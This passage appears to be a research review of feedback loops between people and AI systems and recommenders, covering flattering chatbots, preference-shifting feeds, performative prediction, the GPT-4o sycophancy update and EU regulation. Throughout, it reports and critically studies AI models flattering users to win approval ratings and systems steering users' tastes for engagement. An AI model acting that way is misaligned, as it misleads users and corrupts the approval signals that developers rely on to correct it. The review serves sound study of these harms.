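This preference for flattering answers is stronger than the lean towards agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in public collections of human judgements. That may be because paid annotators usually judge answers to someone else's question, whereas a user with a personal conflict has something at stake. But in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, people also preferred flattering answers about a conflict that was not their own.

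Cheng and colleagues measured two links in the loop but did not connect them, because they did not train a model on the ratings. It is also unclear whether the first link causes the second. People may give high ratings because they have always liked to hear that they are right. In that case, the assistant's agreement raises its ratings, and people's added certainty is a side effect that doesn't affect them. The loop would be stronger if weeks of flattery made people less tolerant of honest advice, because the assistant would then have changed the preference its training relies on.

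An experiment could test this by giving people either a flattering or a blunt assistant for several weeks, then asking both groups to rate the same new answers. If the people used to flattery rated blunt answers lower than the other group did, the assistant would have changed their preferences in a way that future training could pick up.

### Attachment and reliance

People who use an assistant for weeks may come to want its company as well as its answers. Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial that followed people over time and varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with them. *Tailored to you* summarizes the trial as finding that relationship-seeking behaviour had some effects on attachment, but that personalization had no detectable effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health.

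A person can therefore become more attached to a chatbot without any sign that it improves their life. This matters for training because attachment may make users return more often without making them rate the chatbot more highly. If so, a company that optimizes for return visits would reward relationship-seeking, while one that optimizes for ratings might not.

The trial measured attachment by self-report, so it does not show how much people would rely on the chatbot when a friend was also available. Cheng and colleagues also relied on self-report when they studied reliance. People said they would return to the flattering chatbot, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

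## Has the whole loop been observed outside simulations?

To observe the whole feedback loop, a study has to show that a system changed people and that this change then altered the system. Most experiments with real people, including those on flattering advice, don't test the second step. None of the studies that come closest shows both steps for preferences.

An app that only detects a taste the user already had doesn't meet this condition. The experiment on X came closer, because people followed new accounts that altered their later feeds, but it did not show that changed opinions led them to follow those accounts.

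House prices provide the clearest case of influence in both directions. Zillow, a US property website, publishes an estimate of each home's value. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* measured how buyers and sellers respond to these estimates by using updates to Zillow's algorithm, which changed the estimates for reasons unrelated to the housing market. The estimates affected how homes were listed and sold, and each listing or sale quickly changed the estimates for that home and comparable ones. Errors could circulate this way, but in a simulation they soon died out. However, the study concerns prices, and a seller who asks for more money after seeing a high estimate hasn't changed preferences.

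### Sleep reminders on a short-video app

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomized experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip, so it directly affected at most one video in a feed of typically about 400 a day.

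Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but that week it raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. These averages include many people who never saw a reminder, since only 18.5% of the boosted group received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder only because of the boost. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was undetectable.

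Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. In their model, θ is a user's true liking for a kind of content and m is the platform's estimate of it. New data move the estimate a fraction ω of the way towards θ, and the platform changes its recommendations only if that movement exceeds a threshold Δ:

ω × |θ − m| > Δ

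Suppose that m is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and Δ is 0.1. The user rarely sees celebrity clips, so ordinary browsing reveals little about this taste. If ω is 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.04, which is less than Δ, so the recommendations stay the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, which exceeds Δ and triggers an update. The feed then suits the user better even after the boost ends.

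The main evidence for such an update is that the platform's recommendations changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that were for games was 3.9% larger in the boosted group than in the control group. The share for anime was 2.5% larger, and the share for books was 2.4% smaller. These are relative changes, so games rose only from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%. Categories gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity content in its fans' feeds before the experiment.

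People also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, in almost every category. This increase was not clearly largest for content related to celebrities, as it should have been if the clips had simply advertised them. Live-stream viewing, which doesn't depend on the short-video recommender, didn't change. This makes it less likely that the campaign just made people fonder of the app, although Luo and colleagues can't fully rule that out.

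Other results fit the explanation less well. After the campaign, the share of celebrity content rose by 0.6%, much less than the share of games did. The theory predicts that the platform would learn most about users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later might have received a different mix of videos even if the platform had not updated its estimate of their tastes.

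The experiment therefore supports the system-learning half of the loop better than the preference-change half. In the model, θ never changes, so the system is discovering existing demand. Preferences may still have shifted. Late-night use remained higher after the effect on overall use had faded, which could be because some people had got into the habit of staying up. But Luo and colleagues measured only use, and people who watch videos late at night may well wish they were asleep.

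### Biased judgements passed from people to AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested both directions in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers then answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

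Next, a new group of 50 people did the task alone and then with the model. In each round with the model, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. The main measure was their first answer, which they could not have copied from the model's answer in that round. A parallel experiment replaced the model with people who had studied the first group's answers.

| "More sad" answers (50% would be unbiased) | AI in the middle | People in the middle |
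|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Final group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Final group, after seeing the others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The final group's bias grew over time with the AI model, and "more sad" answers reached 61% in the last block of trials. The bias did not detectably change with human partners. People also changed their answers more often when the AI disagreed with them (33% of the time) than when another person did (11%).

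The model amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", always guessing "sad" is the best strategy, and a model trained on such labels did that. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the model reproduced the bias without increasing it. People's real answers were right only 63% of the time, so they were inconsistent enough for the model to amplify their bias.

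The human partners were also less biased than the model, so the comparison partly reflects the answers the final group saw. To separate this from people's attitudes to AI, Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels. People's "more sad" answers reached 55% in the last block both when they thought the AI's answers came from a person and when they thought human answers came from an AI. Both the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed.

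Another experiment shows that the same process can spread accuracy as well as bias. People estimated what percentage of a set of dots were moving right. After practice with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 at the start. Practice with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

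Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

The face experiment comes close to a complete loop, but it used new people at each stage. An AI trained on the first group's answers influenced the final group, but nobody trained another AI on the final group's answers. Those answers were more biased than the first group's, so a second model might have amplified the bias further. However, people working alone tended to correct their initial bias within the first block of trials, so the AI's influence might also have faded before it reached a new model.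 The experiments measured judgements, not preferences, and did not test how long the changes lasted.

### ChatGPT updates and what people write about

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, collected over a year through a website offering access to the models. If a chatbot learns popular ideas from its users and repeats them, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink. The researchers treat this narrowing as an early sign of the lock-in their theorem describes.

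They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Its diversity score depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, for example, the score would be 1 if the smallest branch containing both concepts were always the whole tree, and 0.5 if that branch always held 100 concepts.

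To test whether model updates affected this score, Qiu and colleagues looked for abrupt bends in its trend, a method called a regression kink design. If diversity fell by one point a month before an update and by three points a month afterwards, the trend line would bend at the update, even without a sudden drop that day.

On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates with enough data. The other results were mixed. At the last update of GPT-3.5, only two of six measures showed a significant downward bend, and one tended in the opposite direction. Over the whole year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

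Updates might also attract different users, so the researchers compared each person's messages over time among the most active 1% of users. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

The bends could have causes other than a feedback loop. A new version might refuse more political questions or write better code, and people would immediately start typing different things. Something else, such as the news, could also have changed around the same time. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why diversity fell.

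Qiu and colleagues assumed the other half of the loop. They reasoned that OpenAI trained each new version on newer human data, but they did not test whether earlier versions had changed those data or whether any such change affected the new model. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may be just as devout as before.

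### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", which makes their influence unusually easy to trace. Human feedback is one likely source of this overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares two versions of Meta's Llama model, only one of which was trained on human preferences. That version used the adjective "nuanced" 51 times per million words, while the other used it less than once.

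Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between pairs of research summaries that differed mainly in how many such words they contained. They recruited participants from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, to resemble the workers who often rate answers for AI companies. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Training could turn this slight preference into a strong habit, but Juzek and Ward did not test this by training a model on the choices.

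The opposite direction, AI's influence on people, is harder to measure in writing, because a chatbot may have written the text. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found a clear change in wording but could not distinguish machine-written text from writing by people who had absorbed the style. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had also become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences. But speakers may read from scripts, so later studies turned to unscripted conversation.

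*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) analysed 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts on science and technology. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common after ChatGPT's release and six became less common. The overall rise was statistically significant, while their synonyms showed no significant rise. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, but the word was too rare for that result to be significant on its own. The study does not establish whether AI caused the change or whether the language was already moving that way.

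*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. Its current version covers 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous speech. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, a combination of other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

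In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, fictitious release dates, they found no comparable rise in these words.

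They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The researchers chose the words at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot can change how people speak, at least for a few minutes.

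The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. People may have started avoiding a word that made them sound like a chatbot, or they may have encountered it less often because newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the decline began when "delve" was becoming notorious and OpenAI was making GPT-4o available for free.

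Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and similar words became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers from April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly linked them to ChatGPT. Because the decline began before GPT-4o came out in May, Geng and Trotta think writers were avoiding these words. "Significant", a common word that arouses less suspicion, kept rising. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) instead describes AI-favoured words in papers as rising and falling as the models developed. Each account may be true of different words.

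This history could contain a whole loop. GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier models did, and Yakura and colleagues interpret the change as OpenAI's reaction to the word's reputation. If they are right, a model changed how people spoke, people noticed, and their response changed later models. But the researchers measured only the models' output, and a change in training data or methods made for other reasons could have had the same effect. This loop would also have corrected the habit instead of reinforcing it.

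For the loop to reinforce itself, people who had picked up a chatbot's vocabulary would have to pass it on to later models through published text or their ratings. Yakura and colleagues plausibly argue that human language is no longer an independent source of training data, but they did not trace any of these podcasts into a model's training. Vocabulary is also only loosely related to preference, since people can say "delve" without wanting or believing anything new.

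### Which half each study establishes

| Study | From system to people | From people to system | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* | Shown for home listings and sales | Shown for price estimates | Any change in preferences |
| Luo and colleagues | Shown for use of the app | Supported by changes in recommendations | Evidence that tastes changed |
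| Glickman and Sharot | Shown for judgements in the laboratory | Shown, but only with people the AI had not influenced | An AI trained on the people it had influenced |
| Qiu and colleagues | Suggested by changes in users' topics | Assumed | Evidence that users' changed messages affected the next model |
| Juzek and Ward | Not tested | Supported by raters' slight preference | Raters whose preferences AI had changed |
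| Anderson and colleagues | Suggested by changes in speech | Not tested | Evidence that AI caused the change |
| Yakura and colleagues | Shown for word choice | Not tested; later models favour "delve" less | Evidence that people's changed speech affected later models |

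## Why do designers rarely model the loop?

Companies that run recommenders and assistants know that their users change, and they retrain their systems to keep up. But they seldom use an interaction model, which would also describe how the system's outputs change the users. Two Google projects are partial exceptions, and they help show which of the usual explanations for this gap matter most.

### How common is the omission?

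Dean and colleagues argue that standard design methods leave out half of the loop, the system's effect on users' preferences. Many recommenders use a "two-tower" model, in which one part computes an embedding for each user and the other does so for each item. Retraining updates these embeddings, but the method treats the preferences behind them as fixed. It therefore can't predict that showing someone baking videos today will make them keener on baking next month.

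Designers who use reinforcement learning often train their systems on simulated users, and the simulators simplify how people change. Most simulators leave out creators' reactions and keep the supply of content fixed.

Some researchers do build interaction models, mostly to anticipate harms or to design algorithms that limit them. Dean and colleagues found much less work that measures these interactions on real platforms or builds them into realistic simulators. They blame this gap partly on a lack of contact between the people who develop the models and the people who build recommenders.

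Their paper reviews published research on content recommendation, so it can't show what companies do in private. But Google researchers have described the industry similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote that most practical recommenders estimate immediate engagement without accounting for how recommendations affect users' later behaviour.

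Since then, the theory seems to have changed more than the practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the field that studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Yet *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another review, describes retraining as the main response to such changes. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) optimizes recommendations over a user's session, which is far shorter than the weeks or months in which a taste might develop. Meta trained its social chatbot one reply at a time. The Netflix study of 2026 updated its estimate of each user's preferences from their viewing, but didn't separate out the part that earlier recommendations had created.

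### Google's study of ad blindness

Google has measured how its search ads change users and has acted on the results. Users learn to ignore ads after repeatedly seeing poor ones, and become more willing to click after seeing good ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the method used to measure this learning.

An ordinary test can't isolate what users have learned. If Google shows more ads and people click on a smaller share of them, the extra ads may be worse, or people may have learned to ignore ads in general. The researchers therefore compared two groups that saw the same kind of ads on the same day. One group had been getting the new ads for months. The other was a fresh random sample each day, drawn from users who normally got the old ads. Suppose the first group clicks on 9% of the ads and the second clicks on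 10%. Both groups are seeing the new ads, so the one-point gap reflects what the first group has learned.

After an ordinary test ended, the researchers also showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference between the groups again had to come from past exposure.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts this long-run change from early measures of ad quality. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

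This work covers both directions of the loop. The ads changed users' behaviour, and Google's engineers manually changed the ads in response. The studies measured clicking, averaged over groups of browser cookies, so they don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Still, they show that a company can measure slow changes in its users' behaviour when it wants to.

### YouTube's longer horizon

YouTube trained a recommender to count later rewards but didn't measure how users changed. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that proposed videos for YouTube's homepage and sidebar. The model kept a running summary of each user's history, called the user's state, and learned which recommendations preceded more engagement.

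The "long term" reward in this system covered 4 to 10 hours. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a related YouTube design whose horizon reflects the expected length of a session. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* reports a live test of that design, in which estimating longer-term value significantly increased engagement. These horizons extend beyond a single click but would miss most of the effects of a habit that takes weeks to form.

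The recommender also had to learn from logs that older recommenders had produced. To correct for this, the exact method multiplies three ratios, each comparing the new recommender with the old ones:

- how often users would be in a given state
- how likely the recommender would be to suggest a given video in that state
- how likely it would be to make the recommendations that came afterwards

Chen and colleagues kept only the second ratio because the full product can make the estimates extremely unstable. The first ratio accounts for a new recommender leading users into different states. Their mathematics therefore included this effect, but the working system left part of it out.

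In a 2019 talk, Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The New York Times reported the remark in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), about a man drawn into far-right politics. YouTube told the newspaper that reinforcement learning was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos. In the paper, a state is a summary of someone's history, so moving a user to a new state could just mean getting them to watch something new. But YouTube evidently wanted to broaden what people watched, and the published tests did not measure whether this changed their tastes.

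### Why fixed preferences are convenient

If a person's preferences are fixed, all their past choices are evidence of the same preferences, so data collected by an old system remain useful for training a new one. But if preferences respond to the system, each possible system would produce a somewhat different user, and the company has data only about users shaped by its past systems. Carroll and colleagues accept that assuming static preferences is convenient, but argue that it can lead developers to reward influence that users don't want.

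This explains why so many methods start from fixed preferences, and YouTube's dropped ratios show that even a well-funded team has trouble moving beyond them. It doesn't explain why companies stop there, because Google measured what users had learned about ads without a detailed theory of their minds. Hohnhold and colleagues credit better experiments more than sophisticated modelling.

Suitable data are also scarce. Preferences are hidden, and the system's own predictions confound attempts to infer its influence from ordinary logs. Chen and colleagues considered simulating realistic recommendation data unworkable, so they could learn how people react to a recommendation only by showing it to them. Google had enormous amounts of data on clicks but very little on how users change. Each of its long-term ad studies usually took about three months and yielded one data point for the predictive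 model.

### What scores, tests and teams leave out

Engagement scores count an hour spent on an old interest the same as an hour spent on one the feed created. In one YouTube test, a new version led people to watch 0.53% more videos with no clear change in viewing time, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. In another, viewing time rose by 0.85% while the number of videos fell by 0.16%, and they saw that as an improvement too. They may have been right both times, but the numbers could have been the same if viewers had come to want different things or later regretted the extra time.

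YouTube ran these tests for several days, but short-term effects don't always predict long-term ones (Hohnhold and O'Brien, *Focus on the Long-Term*, 2015). A company that releases updates every few weeks can't wait three months to evaluate each one. But short tests can't fully explain why designers rarely model the loop, because Google ran a limited number of long studies and used them to interpret its short ones.

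Another possible reason is that the work is divided among teams. The YouTube model was one of many that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals. Chen and colleagues did not control many of the systems that produced the data they learned from. In such an arrangement, each team can improve its own score while no one is responsible for how the whole feed affects viewers over a year. This evidence is indirect. The goals that companies set for their teams and the results they reward would provide stronger evidence.

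### Money and disagreement

Companies may have little reason to check whether their systems are changing users when those changes make them money. Several current and former YouTube employees anonymously told The New York Times that the company's leaders had been obsessed with engagement in the mid-2010s and rarely considered whether the algorithms were fuelling extreme content. YouTube denied that its recommendations steered people towards such content. *When Predictions Shape Reality* discusses "performative power", which is how much a company can change people through its predictions. A company with a lot of it can steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

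Commercial incentives can also encourage research, as the ad studies show. Ad blindness threatened Google's revenue, so Google profited from measuring it. If a feed gives someone a new taste that increases their viewing, the company gains whether or not it understands why. This explanation best fits the difference between the two Google projects, although two cases are far too few to confirm it.

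There is also no agreement on which changes in users' preferences are bad. Google's ad team hardly faced this problem, because users and the company both benefited from better ads. But a team that found its feed had made people fonder of baking wouldn't know whether to prevent this, welcome it or ignore it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success for a system whose users' preferences change, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Whose preferences should count is a separate dispute, but the lack of an answer gives designers an honest reason to avoid the subject.

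A company can still measure how much its system changes people before anyone decides which changes are acceptable.

### Does frequent retraining solve the problem?

A designer could reply that none of this matters if the system retrains often enough. When a viewer develops a taste for baking, the app soon detects the change and adjusts, whatever caused it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out where this process leads. A prediction is "performative" if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory covers both directions of the loop, but it assumes how people respond rather than measuring it.

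Suppose an app predicts how many baking videos a viewer will watch each month and fills the feed accordingly. The average number watched is

10 + 0.5 × prediction

After each month, the app retrains and uses the latest average as its next prediction.

| Month | Prediction | Average number watched | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
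| Long run | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Retraining converges to 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point "performatively stable", meaning the model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. Half of the viewing at this point exists only because the app predicted it, but to an engineer who tracks only the error, it would look as if the app had caught up with a drifting taste. The prediction is accurate, but the calculation doesn't measure whether watching 20 videos is better for the viewer than watching 10.

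Retraining is guaranteed to converge if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly people respond to the model, and γ and β describe the error measure that training minimizes. γ is the least curvature the error can have, so a large γ means the error rises steeply away from the best prediction. β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change with changes in the prediction or the data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the baking example, ε is 0.5 and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20, which matches the theorem.

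When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If the average were 10 + prediction, the prediction would rise by 10 every month without limit. If it were 10 − prediction, an app that started at 10 would alternate between 10 and 0 forever. The theorem also requires the error measure to have a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally not the case for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by assuming that people respond to the model's predictions instead of its internal parameters.

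### What a stable prediction leaves out

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that when predictions affect people strongly enough, they can be accurate under several outcomes, some of which leave people better off than others. Retraining may lead to any of these outcomes, so designers can't tell from accuracy alone whether they have reached a good one.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company deploys it. This assumption leaves out habits that build up over time. It also doesn't hold for Dean and colleagues' bored viewer, whose attention depends on the quality of earlier videos as well as the current one.

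The theory doesn't include a no-system baseline either. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory can't define the effect of deploying a model compared with not deploying one. The theory can therefore show that an app has stopped changing its viewers, but not how different they are from what they would have been without it.

Success with current users may also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app that learns from its existing users, when the goal is to draw conclusions about everyone who might use it. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it, although retraining on the altered data can sometimes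 improve the guarantees on those conclusions.

Modeling the loop doesn't automatically help either. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, with viewers in place of coin tosses and numbers added, shows why. Suppose an app predicts how likely each viewer is to watch a baking video. If it predicted 50% for everyone, half the viewers would have a 70% chance of watching and the other half a 30% chance. For every 10 points the app moves a viewer's prediction away from 50%, that viewer's true probability moves 2 points in the same direction.

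| | Prediction for keen viewers | True probability for keen viewers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest possible error | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The results for the other viewers mirror these. Repeated retraining settles on predictions that are exactly right. A designer who accounted for the loop and minimized the error would instead choose exaggerated predictions, which are less accurate as probabilities but push the two groups further apart, making each viewer's choice easier to guess. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes success in this framework as making the population highly predictable. An interaction model helps protect people only if the objective includes something besides accuracy or engagement.

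### Case study: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows that a company can follow its usual process and still release a system that exploits users' approval. The company's two accounts of the episode mostly cover how users shape the system, which is only one direction of the loop.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

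Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In that trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial couldn't provide an independent check because it relied partly on approval, which the model had been trained partly to earn.

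People who tested the model by hand were less comfortable with it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But the testers had not been asked to look specifically for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI chose to trust good numbers over a vague human objection. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

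Several of the explanations above apply here. The approval ratings were easy to collect, the trial relied on what users liked at the time, and the team had assessed the changes separately. OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. But a simple test of whether the model praised bad ideas could have caught this failure, so a full interaction model probably wasn't necessary to prevent it.

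Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

These measures mainly address what the model does. A test for flattery can show that a new version agrees too much, but it can't show whether months of use have made people less willing to hear criticism. To find that out, OpenAI would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who had used a different version. Neither account mentions a plan to do this.

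### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to study their effects on users. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to public debate, elections, minors and mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then reduce these risks and pay for independent audits. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

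These duties have applied to the first group of designated platforms since 2023. They could cover induced preference shifts that lead to one of the listed harms, but the law doesn't require companies to measure such shifts or build an interaction model. An assistant is covered only if the European Commission designates it, or a part of it such as a search function.

The Commission has begun to apply the Act to feed design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive features, including its highly personalized recommender, and had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' well-being. TikTok rejected the finding.

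The EU's AI Act deals with influence more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A feed that gradually changes people's tastes would rarely meet all of these conditions.

The AI Act also mentions feedback loops by name. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit the chance that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses. It would make little difference to entertainment feeds or general-purpose assistants, which are not on the high-risk list as such. The list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and systems intended to influence elections.

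Separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one such risk, but mainly addresses models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. This is a narrower problem than a gradual change in what ordinary users want.

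Outside researchers may be able to measure some of what companies don't. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study these risks. Records alone won't remove confounding, but they could show how platforms chose what each user saw, and whether any of those choices were random.

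## What can designers do, and whose preferences should count?

Designers who want to account for a system's influence have to predict how it will change people, then decide which changes to discourage. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do both before a new recommender is released. Their method covers both directions of the feedback loop, but they tested it only on simulated users.

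### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences from their history, then uses the estimate to predict their next choice.
2. Let the new recommender serve simulated copies of these people. After each simulated choice, the model updates its estimate of the person's preferences and the recommender offers new items.
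3. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones, meaning preferences that the designers have some reason to trust.
4. Train the recommender in this simulation, with a penalty for moving people away from the safe preferences.

Carroll and colleagues use two kinds of safe preferences: those the person started with, and those the person would have developed "naturally", which they approximate with a feed of random items. At each step, the recommender then tries to maximize

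r(current) + ν₁ × r(initial) + ν₂ × r(natural)

All three terms score the same item, the one the user picks from the new recommender's list.

- r(current) is how well the item suits the user's preferences at that moment, including any change the recommender has caused. An ordinary recommender maximizes only this term.
- r(initial) is how well the item suits the preferences the user started with.
- r(natural) is how well the item suits the preferences the user would have had by then with the random feed.
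- ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe terms count. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

Suppose a feed of baking videos makes a viewer so keen on baking that the videos score 8 by the viewer's new preferences, but only 1 by the initial ones and 2 by the natural ones. A more varied feed scores 6, 5 and 5. The baking feed wins on engagement alone, by 8 to 6, but the varied feed wins on the full objective, which adds all three scores, by 16 to 11. A shift in preferences incurs no penalty if the same videos score just as highly by the initial and natural preferences.

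### What the penalty did in simulation

The simulated users tended to move towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain by steering users towards those preferences. They trained recommenders with short and long optimization horizons, with and without the penalty. The table shows total scores over a simulated session.

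| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty raised that score from −0.08 to 6.21 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might well refuse to accept. The penalized recommender's engagement was only 8% lower than that of the unpenalized myopic recommender.

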